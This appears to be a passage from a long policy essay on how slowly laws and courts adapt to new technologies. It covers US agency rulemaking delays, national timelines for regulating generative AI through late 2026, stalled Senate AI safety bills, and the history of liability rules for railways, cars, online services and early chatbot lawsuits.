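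Yackee and Yackee tested this by comparing Interior Department proposals from before and after the end of 1975, when ossification is supposed to have set in. The department finalized about 90 percent of the earlier proposals within a year, but only 65 percent of the later ones. Even so, it issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period and still completed 88 percent of its proposals. Fewer than 1 percent of its final rules took five years or more.

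*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) is a larger study that covered every active federal rulemaking agency. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), the sample included 14,495 rules, and agencies completed most of them well within two years of proposing them. Rules that went through White House review moved faster on average, after controlling for deadlines and agency budgets. This may be because agencies give more attention to rules that the White House will read, rather than because review itself speeds them up. For rules that had already taken about 21 months, review was associated with further delay.

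Pierce accepts that agencies finish most rules quickly. He says the ossification thesis was only ever about the small number of high-stakes, controversial rules, roughly a hundred a year, and admits that its supporters, himself included, often describe it too broadly. He also objects to measuring the time a rule takes from its proposal. Courts may strike down a final rule that differs too much from the published draft, so agencies do most of the work before they publish anything.

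The EPA figures support Pierce on when to start counting, since almost three quarters of the time came before the proposal. But he also applies the EPA ratio to the Interior Department and suggests that most of its rules really took six to eight years. That estimate is doubtful, because a rule on fishing in a wildlife refuge doesn't need the years of preparation that a limit on a toxic air pollutant does.

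The Cato Institute's data come closer to testing Pierce's claim, because he roughly equates high-stakes rules with those that have large economic effects. Nearly half of the 361 rules took less than a year, and about 11 percent took more than five. However, many rules with large economic effects are routine yearly updates of Medicare payments, which are costly but seldom raise new questions. The measured time may also start too late, because it begins when a rule first appears in the government's public agenda. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda* found that about a quarter of the proposed rules it examined had not been listed there earlier as planned proposals.

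The two sides are therefore mostly describing different kinds of rules. Routine rules take about a year, while contested rules that need new scientific evidence often take four to eight years from the start of work. A rule requiring AI companies to report serious accidents might be fairly quick to make. A rule requiring them to prove a model is safe before release would probably be slow to make, because companies would fight it and regulators would have to settle what counts as proof.

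None of these studies counts the rules that agencies never proposed because they expected to lose in court, and newer evidence has the same gap. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and found signs that states issue plenty of rules under similar constraints, though these leaders may judge their own agencies' output too favorably.

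### Legislatures and elections

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, in January 2012. The European Parliament voted on its version in March 2014, but national governments did not agree on theirs until June 2015. Parliament and the governments adopted the final text in April 2016, and companies had two years to prepare before the law applied in May 2018. The decision lag, from proposal to adoption, was four years and three months. The whole process took six years and four months.

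The regulation replaced a 1995 directive that had protected personal data throughout, though less effectively, so it would be misleading to say that Europe took 23 years to update its privacy law. Harm did not stop on the day the new law applied. France's regulator imposed the first large fine, 50 million euros on Google, eight months later.

American communications law shows a longer gap, with 62 years between the Communications Act of 1934 and its overhaul in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Television, communications satellites, mobile phones and the early web all arrived in between. But Congress amended the old act many times, and the Federal Communications Commission began regulating cable television in the 1960s under its general powers. The Supreme Court upheld its authority to do so in 1968. A broadly worded statute can therefore let an agency regulate a new technology before the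 legislature passes a new law. How long a country needs to regulate AI depends partly on how much its existing laws cover.

Elections add delays that have little to do with the subject of a rule. An American bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress has to start again in the next one. Agencies hurry to issue rules before a change of president. *Midnight Regulations Update*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center, cites an earlier finding that when the White House changed parties, the outgoing administration produced 17 percent more regulation in its last quarter than was produced in the same months of non-election years. Regulation was measured by pages in the government's official journal, which is crude because a long rule is not necessarily an important one. According to GAO, every new administration from a different party since 1981 has then asked agencies to delay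 its predecessor's late rules.

OSHA lost more than eight years of work when Congress struck down its standard on repetitive strain and similar injuries in March 2001. The agency had begun the standard in 1992 and published it in November 2000, a week after the presidential election. The law Congress used also bars OSHA from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. A rule that takes four years can just fit into one presidential term, but an average OSHA standard takes almost two terms.

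### Whether slowness catches mistakes

Some of the delay allows better scrutiny. White House review changed 10 of the 12 rules it covered in GAO's 2009 sample, and in five of those it changed the regulatory text itself. One change cut how long dietary supplement makers had to keep reserve samples from three years to two. Manufacturers may see that as correcting a mistake, though a consumer group may think it weakened the rule.

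Explanations of rules have also improved. Yackee and Yackee found that the average final rule from the Interior Department's National Park Service grew from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 afterward. In 1959, the service changed the rules for two parks in Utah and wrote only that it had considered all relevant matters. In 1986, when it limited signs and structures in a park opposite the White House, it answered comments in nearly 6,000 words. Opponents of a rule can make much more use of the longer explanation, although length alone doesn't make the rule better.

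OSHA's fastest standard shows the risk of rushing. In 1989 the agency set exposure limits for 428 substances after only 15 months' work, and in 1992 a court threw out all of them because OSHA had not justified each one separately. The Cato Institute likewise argues that agencies analyze rushed rules less carefully, though its magazine advocates more checks on regulators in any case.

Much of the delay has no such justification. A quarter of OSHA's standards took ten years or more, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. GAO's Revae Moran could not find out why a scaffold standard took 19 years because nobody had documented the reasons, according to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*. Officials also told GAO that work on several standards stalled when OSHA's leaders shifted their attention to a different standard.

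OSHA finished standards much faster when it had a deadline. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 months for the other 49. A deadline would not halve the time for every rule, because Congress had excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps and may have set deadlines for rules that were easier to write. Still, the gap suggests that a determined legislature could shorten the adaptation lag considerably without abolishing public comment.

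People get hurt during these delays. According to a statement published by the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labor policy, federal investigators urged OSHA to regulate explosive dust in factories. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. OSHA dropped the planned rule from its agenda in 2017.

The value of an extra year of deliberation depends on how long the rule will stay useful. Suppose a rule would prevent ten deaths a year until the technology changes and makes it obsolete. If that happens in 20 years, a year's delay means ten of the 200 preventable deaths occur, and the extra work is worthwhile if it makes the rule about 5 percent more effective. If the technology changes in three years, an immediate rule would prevent 30 deaths, and the delayed rule would have to be over 50 percent more effective to prevent more than that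 in the remaining two years. Careful deliberation therefore suits boilers and scaffolds much better than a technology that changes every few months. This is a reason to make AI rules faster or to slow AI down, but it doesn't show which is better.

### Faster tools and what they give up

An American agency can skip the proposal if it has "good cause", such as when waiting would harm the public. It may then issue an interim final rule, which binds people at once, and take comments afterward. In 2010, health officials used one to require insurers to cover preventive care four months after the Affordable Care Act became law. GAO found that agencies commonly skipped the proposal, issuing about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of others without one between 2003 and 2010. The public then loses the chance to object before the rule takes effect. Agencies often asked for comments on such major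 rules but did not always respond, and courts have held that a right to comment means little if the agency can ignore what people say.

Emergency powers are quicker still, but harder to use. OSHA can issue a temporary standard without public comment if workers face grave danger, and is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. As of 2012, OSHA had not issued a temporary standard since 1983 because it found the necessary evidence too hard to assemble. During the COVID pandemic, it used this power to order large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, and the Supreme Court blocked the order within about ten weeks.

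In the EU, legislators can let the Commission supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts, which avoid the full legislative procedure. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) recommends using them to keep the AI Act's list of high-risk uses up to date. Voters lose some control because their representatives no longer have to approve each change, but Parliament or the Council of national governments can still block a delegated act or revoke the Commission's power to adopt them.

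Regulators can also borrow rules that already exist. During its first two years, in the early 1970s, OSHA could adopt, without public comment, standards that industry and professional bodies had agreed on, and it adopted a great many. Most of them were still unchanged in 2012, despite decades of new machinery. Revising them required the full procedure that OSHA had avoided at the start.

Sunset clauses address that problem by making a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Lawmakers may agree sooner to a rule they know is temporary, but businesses can't be sure what the law will be in a few years, and the same lobbyists return before each deadline. An expiration date also doesn't guarantee that legislators will reassess the law. In 1998, Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years while it studied the question. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent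 in 2016.

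## How fast countries have made rules for generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks governments around the world were dealing with it. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, therefore has a reasonable starting date for every country, unlike electricity and computing. China issued binding rules just over seven months after the release. The US Congress has passed no general AI law in four years.

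The table lists each place's first act that was mainly about AI and put duties on companies offering generative AI. The last column gives an early action by a national regulator or police force under any law, so it has no entries for American states.

| Jurisdiction | First act | Months to adoption | Months to application | Months to early enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim measures on generative AI, July 2023 | 7 | 9 | 5 (police detain a man over a fake news story written with ChatGPT) |
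| EU | AI Act, May 2024 | 18 | 26 for the first bans, 32 for general-purpose models | 4 (Italy's privacy regulator acts against ChatGPT) |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, December 2024 | 25 | 38 | 8 (privacy regulator fines OpenAI) |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | 30 | 30 | 6 (privacy regulator warns OpenAI) |
| UK | No general AI law | – | – | 10 (privacy regulator issues a preliminary notice over Snapchat's chatbot) |
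| US federal government | Executive order, October 2023, rescinded January 2025 | 11 | 14 | 14 (telecoms regulator warns a phone company over AI-voiced calls) |
| California | Training-data disclosure law, September 2024 | 22 | 37 | – |
| New York | Law on companion chatbots, May 2025 | 29 | 35 | – |
| Illinois | Ban on AI therapy, August 2025 | 32 | 32 | – |

These figures depend heavily on which act is counted. California passed its safety law for frontier models in month 34. New York followed in month 37, and its law applies only from January 2027. European legislators took 37 months to pass the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, but the table counts only the last 18. China's regulators also started early, writing rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, before ChatGPT existed. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, those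 rules took effect on 10 January 2023.

Enforcement of the new acts comes even later. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026 (month 44). South Korea promised companies at least a year without fines after its act took effect in January 2026. Japan's act is a borderline entry in the table because it relies on companies to cooperate with the government and contains no fines.

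### China's quick rules and their gaps

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It adopted the measures at an office meeting less than two weeks after comments closed. The regulator's official text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), lists six other national bodies that approved them. The rules, which the agencies issued on 10 July, took effect on 15 August. No legislature had to vote, because earlier statutes had given the agencies the power to make such rules.

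The agencies toned down several duties in the draft and added language encouraging innovation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023). The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version calls for "effective measures" to improve the data's quality. But not all the changes favored companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* notes a new transparency requirement and a duty to deal promptly with illegal content.

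The 2023 measures focused on content, algorithms and personal data. The lawyer Zhao points out in *China's new AI rules* that they offered little guidance on AI agents or on chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. To cover companion chatbots, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on human-like interaction services on 27 December 2025 and allowed about four weeks for comments. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*.

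That second set of rules took six and a half months from draft to application, but it arrived 43 months after ChatGPT's release. Most of the delay therefore came before the draft, while officials were noticing the problem or dealing with other ones. Delegated power shortens the decision lag much more than the recognition lag. It also doesn't guarantee enforcement. Nagar and Eaves (2026) remark in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* that officials often applied China's deepfake rules poorly.

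### The models Europe left out

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. A system that screened job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. This left a gap for a model that could screen applicants, filter spam and write poetry, because it had no single intended use.

National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT, but serious bargaining came afterward. The European Parliament added duties for developers of such models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation instead, partly to protect young European AI companies. The compromise reached in December gave all providers of general-purpose models some duties, such as documenting how they trained them, and gave heavier duties to providers of models that might pose "systemic risk". The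 act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Commission can change without a new law.

Europe's slowness helped here, because if legislators had finished the act in the autumn of 2022, they would have had to reopen it almost at once. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready, and many large European firms lobbied for a delay. Legislators postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, which are 60 and 68 months after ChatGPT's release.

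### What old laws could do in the meantime

Italy used existing data protection law to act against ChatGPT within four months of its release. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age question.

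Italy's data protection authority used the General Data Protection Regulation, so its speed depended on years of earlier lawmaking. Because that law covers only personal data, the authority could ask where the training data came from, but not whether the model would help a hacker or put translators out of work. It did not finish its full investigation until December 2024, when it fined OpenAI 15 million euros. OpenAI said it would appeal.

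American regulators have also extended older laws to generative AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on "artificial" voices in automated calls covered AI-generated ones. The commission had only a narrow question to decide, and the law's existing wording happened to fit.

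Existing laws can produce odd results when their wording fits generative AI badly. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms took down deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. Federal law gave the platforms a strong reason to act on the copyright reports but no reason to act on the privacy reports.

### One party in charge

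Control by a single party removes one common source of delay in passing laws. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their AI laws. Republican-controlled Utah moved faster than any of them and required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI from May 2024.

Industry pressure seems to have somewhat delayed and weakened AI safety laws in California and New York. California's legislature passed a safety bill for frontier models in August 2024, but the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it after heavy opposition from AI companies. The law he signed a year later requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it drops the earlier bill's requirement that they be able to shut their models down. New York's governor took six months to sign a similar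 bill and cut its maximum fines first.

The United States is the clearest evidence that one-party control does not reliably lead to quick rules for AI. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026. They passed a law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but no general rules for AI. The party's leaders did not want them. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China," according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

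### How Congress stalled in September 2026

Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that American AI companies had spent much of the year lobbying for a federal law to resolve the differences among state rules. By September several of their chief executives were asking for more government oversight, and President Trump led the opposition, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Industry pressure therefore explains the federal government's record on AI rules less well than it explains California's.

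On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring an emergency off switch in advanced AI models. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build an off switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks.

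Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried the same shortcut on 29 September. His bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its terms. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable standards. Developers of frontier models would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

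Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, wanted a role for independent judges, and said federal standards must also deal with differing state laws. He was working on a separate bill with senators from both parties, but Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same day, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that it might not appear before the November elections. Cruz's objection was enough to stop Warner's bill because any one senator can block a bill that skips the normal, much slower procedure. Nobody voted on Warner's bill, so it is unclear whether a majority supported it.

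### The White House accord

Also on 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company promised internal controls on its frontier models, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of these steps.

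The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, which the broadcaster CNA reported from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

Four months from signature to working controls would be faster than any statute in the table, but such promises may not last. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments on testing and security from leading AI companies. Shortly before Trump returned to office, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where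 Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but it lasted less than 15 months.

### What the new Congress can change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027, when they can immediately hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Senior House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

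Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and until January 2029 Trump can veto any that pass. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. Some want a new select committee on AI, though Cruz said taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He still hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk.

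A bill with sponsors from both parties probably has the best chance of passing. One such bill is the Frontier Act, which would license independent assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). If no bill passes before a new president takes office, the federal lag will be at least 74 months. The states would keep their own rules in the meantime, since Democratic proposals mostly treat federal law as a minimum that states may exceed.

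### One pace for the whole world

Suppose the world allowed one new generation of AI models per adaptation lag, measured from ChatGPT's release to the first binding act. A new generation could arrive every 7 months at China's pace, which would hardly slow developers down, and every 25 months at South Korea's. The American federal lag has not ended, setting aside the rescinded order, so we know only that it exceeds 48 months. An average that excluded the United States would understate how long countries take to adapt.

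Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, which are at opposite ends of this range. If development everywhere were paced to China, the quickest regulator, American users would have to rely on state laws and company promises. Pacing it to the United States would let a stalemate in the Senate delay development worldwide, and would give AI companies a reason to lobby for any law, however weak, to end the wait. A world pace would need an agreed test of whether a country's rules work, which the dates in the table can't provide. China's first measures mostly regulated content, Europe's act is largely about product safety, and Japan's has no penalties.

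The range may depend on how fast AI advances. Nagar and Eaves expect institutions to diverge more when capabilities grow quickly in a few countries, and less when slower growth gives the others time to learn from the leaders. They have not measured this, but there is a small example among the American states, where New York's governor reworked the state's frontier-model bill along the lines of California's before signing it. A small country could copy the same text quickly, but it would still have to find people able to inspect a frontier model.

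## How long courts took to settle liability for railways, cars and the internet

Courts can respond to a new technology without a new statute, because judges can extend old rules on negligence, contracts and defamation to it. But they have to wait until someone is harmed and sues. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the suit, and the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law offers any remedy. If the suit survives, both sides gather evidence, and most cases settle before trial. An appeals court normally hears a case only after a final judgment, and its ruling binds only the lower courts under it. American injury law is mostly state law, so fifty state supreme courts can reach different answers, and the US Supreme Court usually can't reconcile them. A rule is settled once courts in most places follow it and defendants stop contesting it.

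Case law has one advantage over rulemaking. A court's decision covers the injury that led to the suit, while a new regulation usually protects only people who would otherwise be hurt later.

### Railways and the fellow-servant rule

The rule that kept injured railway workers out of court began with *Priestley v Fowler* (1837). Charles Priestley, who worked for an English butcher named Fowler, broke his thigh in 1835 when an overloaded van gave way. A jury awarded him £100, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the award. Lord Abinger, the presiding judge, feared that masters would otherwise have to compensate a servant whenever a chambermaid put him in a damp bed.

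American judges soon applied this reasoning to railways. Nicholas Farwell, a Massachusetts engine driver, lost his right hand in 1837 after a switchman left a switch in the wrong position and the train ran off the track. In *Farwell v Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw ruled that an employer did not have to pay a worker for injuries caused by a colleague's carelessness. This became known as the fellow-servant rule. A passenger hurt in the same derailment could have sued the company, but Shaw argued that a driver's wages already included extra pay for the danger and that workers were well placed to watch one another.

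Shaw's second argument made little sense on a railway, where a driver could not see what a switchman was doing miles ahead. His first argument has some support. The economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found that non-union wages fell in some dangerous trades once employers had to compensate injured workers, which suggests that workers had been getting some extra pay for the risk. But a little extra pay each year was not much help to a man who lost a hand, and workers had trouble buying good accident insurance.

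Workers and their families therefore bore most of the losses. About 2,000 American railway workers died on the job in the year to June 1889, and some 20,000 were hurt. The investigator Crystal Eastman studied a year of workplace deaths around Pittsburgh in 1906 and 1907 and found that more than half of the married men's families had received $100 or less from the employer.

Some courts let workers sue if the careless colleague was a supervisor, but they disagreed about who counted as one. Georgia abolished the fellow-servant rule for railways in 1856 and Iowa in 1862. Congress passed a national law in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck it down in January 1908 because it also covered workers outside interstate commerce. That April, Congress passed the Federal Employers' Liability Act, which ended the rule for interstate railways 66 years after *Farwell*. Workers still had to prove that the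 company had been negligent.

Workers' compensation removed that requirement. Employers paid fixed benefits for injuries at work, whoever was at fault, and workers gave up the right to sue. New York passed a compulsory law in 1910, but its highest court struck it down in 1911, and voters had to amend the state constitution before legislators could replace it. Courts, which had created the original rule, thus also delayed its replacement. Other states avoided this problem by making their plans nominally voluntary. All but six states had a compensation law by 1920.

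### Cars and the privity rule

Lord Abinger also helped establish the rule that later protected carmakers. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a mail-coach driver sued the man who had promised the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair. The driver lost because he was not a party to that contract. The requirement that an injured person have a contract with the supplier is called privity. It mattered much more once factories sold cars through dealers, because the buyer had a contract only with the dealer and a passenger usually had none.

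Judges made exceptions for dangerous goods. In 1852 New York's highest court let a woman sue the manufacturer of a jar of poisonous belladonna labeled as dandelion extract. It was unclear whether a car counted as dangerous, and two courts disagreed about nearly identical accidents. In 1915 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Cadillac after a wooden wheel collapsed. A year later, New York's highest court ruled against Buick over another wooden wheel.

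Donald MacPherson was hurt in July 1910 when a wheel on his Buick broke. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and could have found the bad wood by inspecting it. In *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people likely to use its product if careless construction would make it dangerous. MacPherson waited nearly six years for this ruling, through a dismissal, a reversal and a second trial. The federal court reversed its own ruling in the Cadillac case in 1919, but Massachusetts kept the privity rule until 1946 and Mississippi kept it until 1966.

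Even then, an injured driver had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, which was difficult without knowing how the car had been made. In 1944, Justice Roger Traynor of California proposed that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even if they had taken care. He argued that manufacturers could prevent many defects and spread the cost of the rest through their prices, whereas one injury might ruin a family. His court adopted this rule, called strict product liability, 19 years later in *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a power tool had thrown a piece of wood at its owner's head. The court applied the rule to Ford the next year. Most other states followed within about fifteen years, much faster than they had accepted *MacPherson*, perhaps because an influential summary of American law included the rule in 1965.

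### The internet and Section 230

The first internet rulings reached opposite results. In *Cubby v CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York threw out a libel claim against an online service over a newsletter published there by an outside firm. CompuServe had not reviewed the newsletter, so the judge compared it to a bookshop, which is liable only if it knew or should have known about the libel. In *Stratton Oakmont v Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge ruled against a rival service over an anonymous post that accused a brokerage of fraud. Prodigy did remove offensive posts, so the judge treated it as a publisher responsible for everything it left up. A service could therefore lower its legal risk by not moderating at all.

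Both rulings came from trial courts, so neither bound the other, and appeals courts could have taken years to choose between them. Prodigy settled its case before any appeals court ruled. Congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden introduced a bill about five weeks after the Prodigy ruling. President Clinton signed a version of it in February 1996 as part of that year's overhaul of communications law, settling the question less than nine months after the ruling.

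Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects good-faith moderation. The law left open whether a service had to act once someone complained. In 1995, an anonymous America Online user posted Kenneth Zeran's phone number in advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing. Angry strangers called Zeran every few minutes, and he complained repeatedly to the company. In *Zeran v America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the company even after it knew about the posts, and other courts followed that ruling.

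The early rule let websites publish reviews and comments from millions of strangers without checking each one. The harm fell on people in Zeran's position, who often could not identify the person responsible. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* notes that courts have applied the law so broadly that it has protected platforms people used to fund terrorism or traffic human beings.

The main dispute now is whether Section 230 protects algorithms that recommend posts. *Anderson v TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after copying a dangerous challenge. The Third Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, ruled that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits treat recommending a post as part of publishing it, which Section 230 protects. Two judges in the Ninth Circuit case thought *Anderson* was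 right, and one of them urged a larger panel of their court to reconsider. Both sides have a reasonable argument, because Congress wrote Section 230 in 1996 with bulletin boards in mind.

Companies may also have to spend longer in court. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not give companies immunity from being sued (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). A company therefore cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case under Section 230. In Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230*, Mike Masnick objects that the law's main benefit was always to end bad cases as early as possible. The concern is strongest for small websites that can't afford a long case. But trial judges can still dismiss weak suits at the start, so the ruling removes only part of that benefit.

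### Quick rules and slow corrections

In all three histories, the first rule came fairly early, and the long wait was for a correction.

| Technology | First rule | Wait for the first rule | Time until its replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Fellow-servant rule, 1842 | 12 years from the first regular American steam trains | 66 years, to the federal act of 1908 |
| Cars | Privity, 1842 | None, since judges took the rule from coaches | 20 years from the first American car sales to *MacPherson* in New York; 70 years in Mississippi |
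| Online services | Section 230, 1996 | 17 years from CompuServe's consumer service | Still in force after 30 years, with courts divided over its reach |

As with electricity, other starting dates would change these figures. Still, the delay might be short if AI were held back only until courts had some liability rule, but it could last most of a lifetime if the rule had to be one that most people considered fair.

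Internet liability was settled quickly only because Congress imposed a rule. Without Congress, the courts would have needed at least a few appeals and probably many more. But judges can also settle a question early without legislation, as they did for railways. In both cases the rule took hold before anyone knew how much harm it would leave without a remedy, and businesses came to depend on it. A railway company that had never budgeted for compensating injured workers had good reason to fight any change, and so does a platform that has never had to check its users' posts.

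A statute can be harder to correct than a judge's rule. Cardozo could change the privity rule in New York because judges had made it. The Fourth Circuit acknowledged that Facebook directed racist, harmful material to receptive users for profit, but considered the breadth of Section 230 a question for Congress. Some senators have proposed repealing Section 230 on a fixed date. If Congress now passed a broad liability shield for AI developers, the law could resolve the uncertainty within months but might take decades to undo.

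### The first AI liability rulings

Section 230 probably protects AI companies less than it protects social media companies, because a chatbot composes its own answers. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* suggests that the law may not cover tools that generate new material from what users provide. So courts have mostly had to rely on older rules on defamation, negligence and defective products.

OpenAI won one of the first AI liability cases in May 2025, when a Georgia judge rejected a libel suit by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters faced an embezzlement claim, and the judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist had not believed it. Two days later, a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies and Google to go ahead. Garcia had sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment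 to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide.

The companies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of them to proceed, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, quotes her as saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE considers her analysis of the issue cursory.

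Lawyers disagree about what else she decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* says she found that the app was a product where the alleged defect was in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The disagreement matters less because she was deciding only whether to dismiss the suit, and her ruling does not bind other judges. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others in early 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

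The number of liability cases against AI companies has grown quickly. In early November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 12 suits over injuries or defamation. A tracker cited in FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* later counted nearly 100 liability cases, though the two trackers may not count the same kinds of cases. One of the best-known is *Raine v OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in August 2025 after his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

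In February 2026 a San Francisco court began to coordinate *Raine* and eleven other cases. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that their main legal questions will reach appeals courts before the end of the decade. That would be up to about five years after the death in *Raine*, a wait similar to the one in *MacPherson*. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in *Raine*, from ChatGPT the month coordination began. A ruling could still be useful, as *MacPherson* was long after carmakers stopped using wooden wheels.

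Other cases were also at an early stage in late 2026:

- In April a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, sue OpenAI while his mother's estate pursued a separate case in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he found the claims different enough to continue side by side.
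- The law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven federal suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.
- Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, but the states filed them separately, so judges could reach different answers.
- OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It had to ask again on 25 November, after the victims' side amended the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

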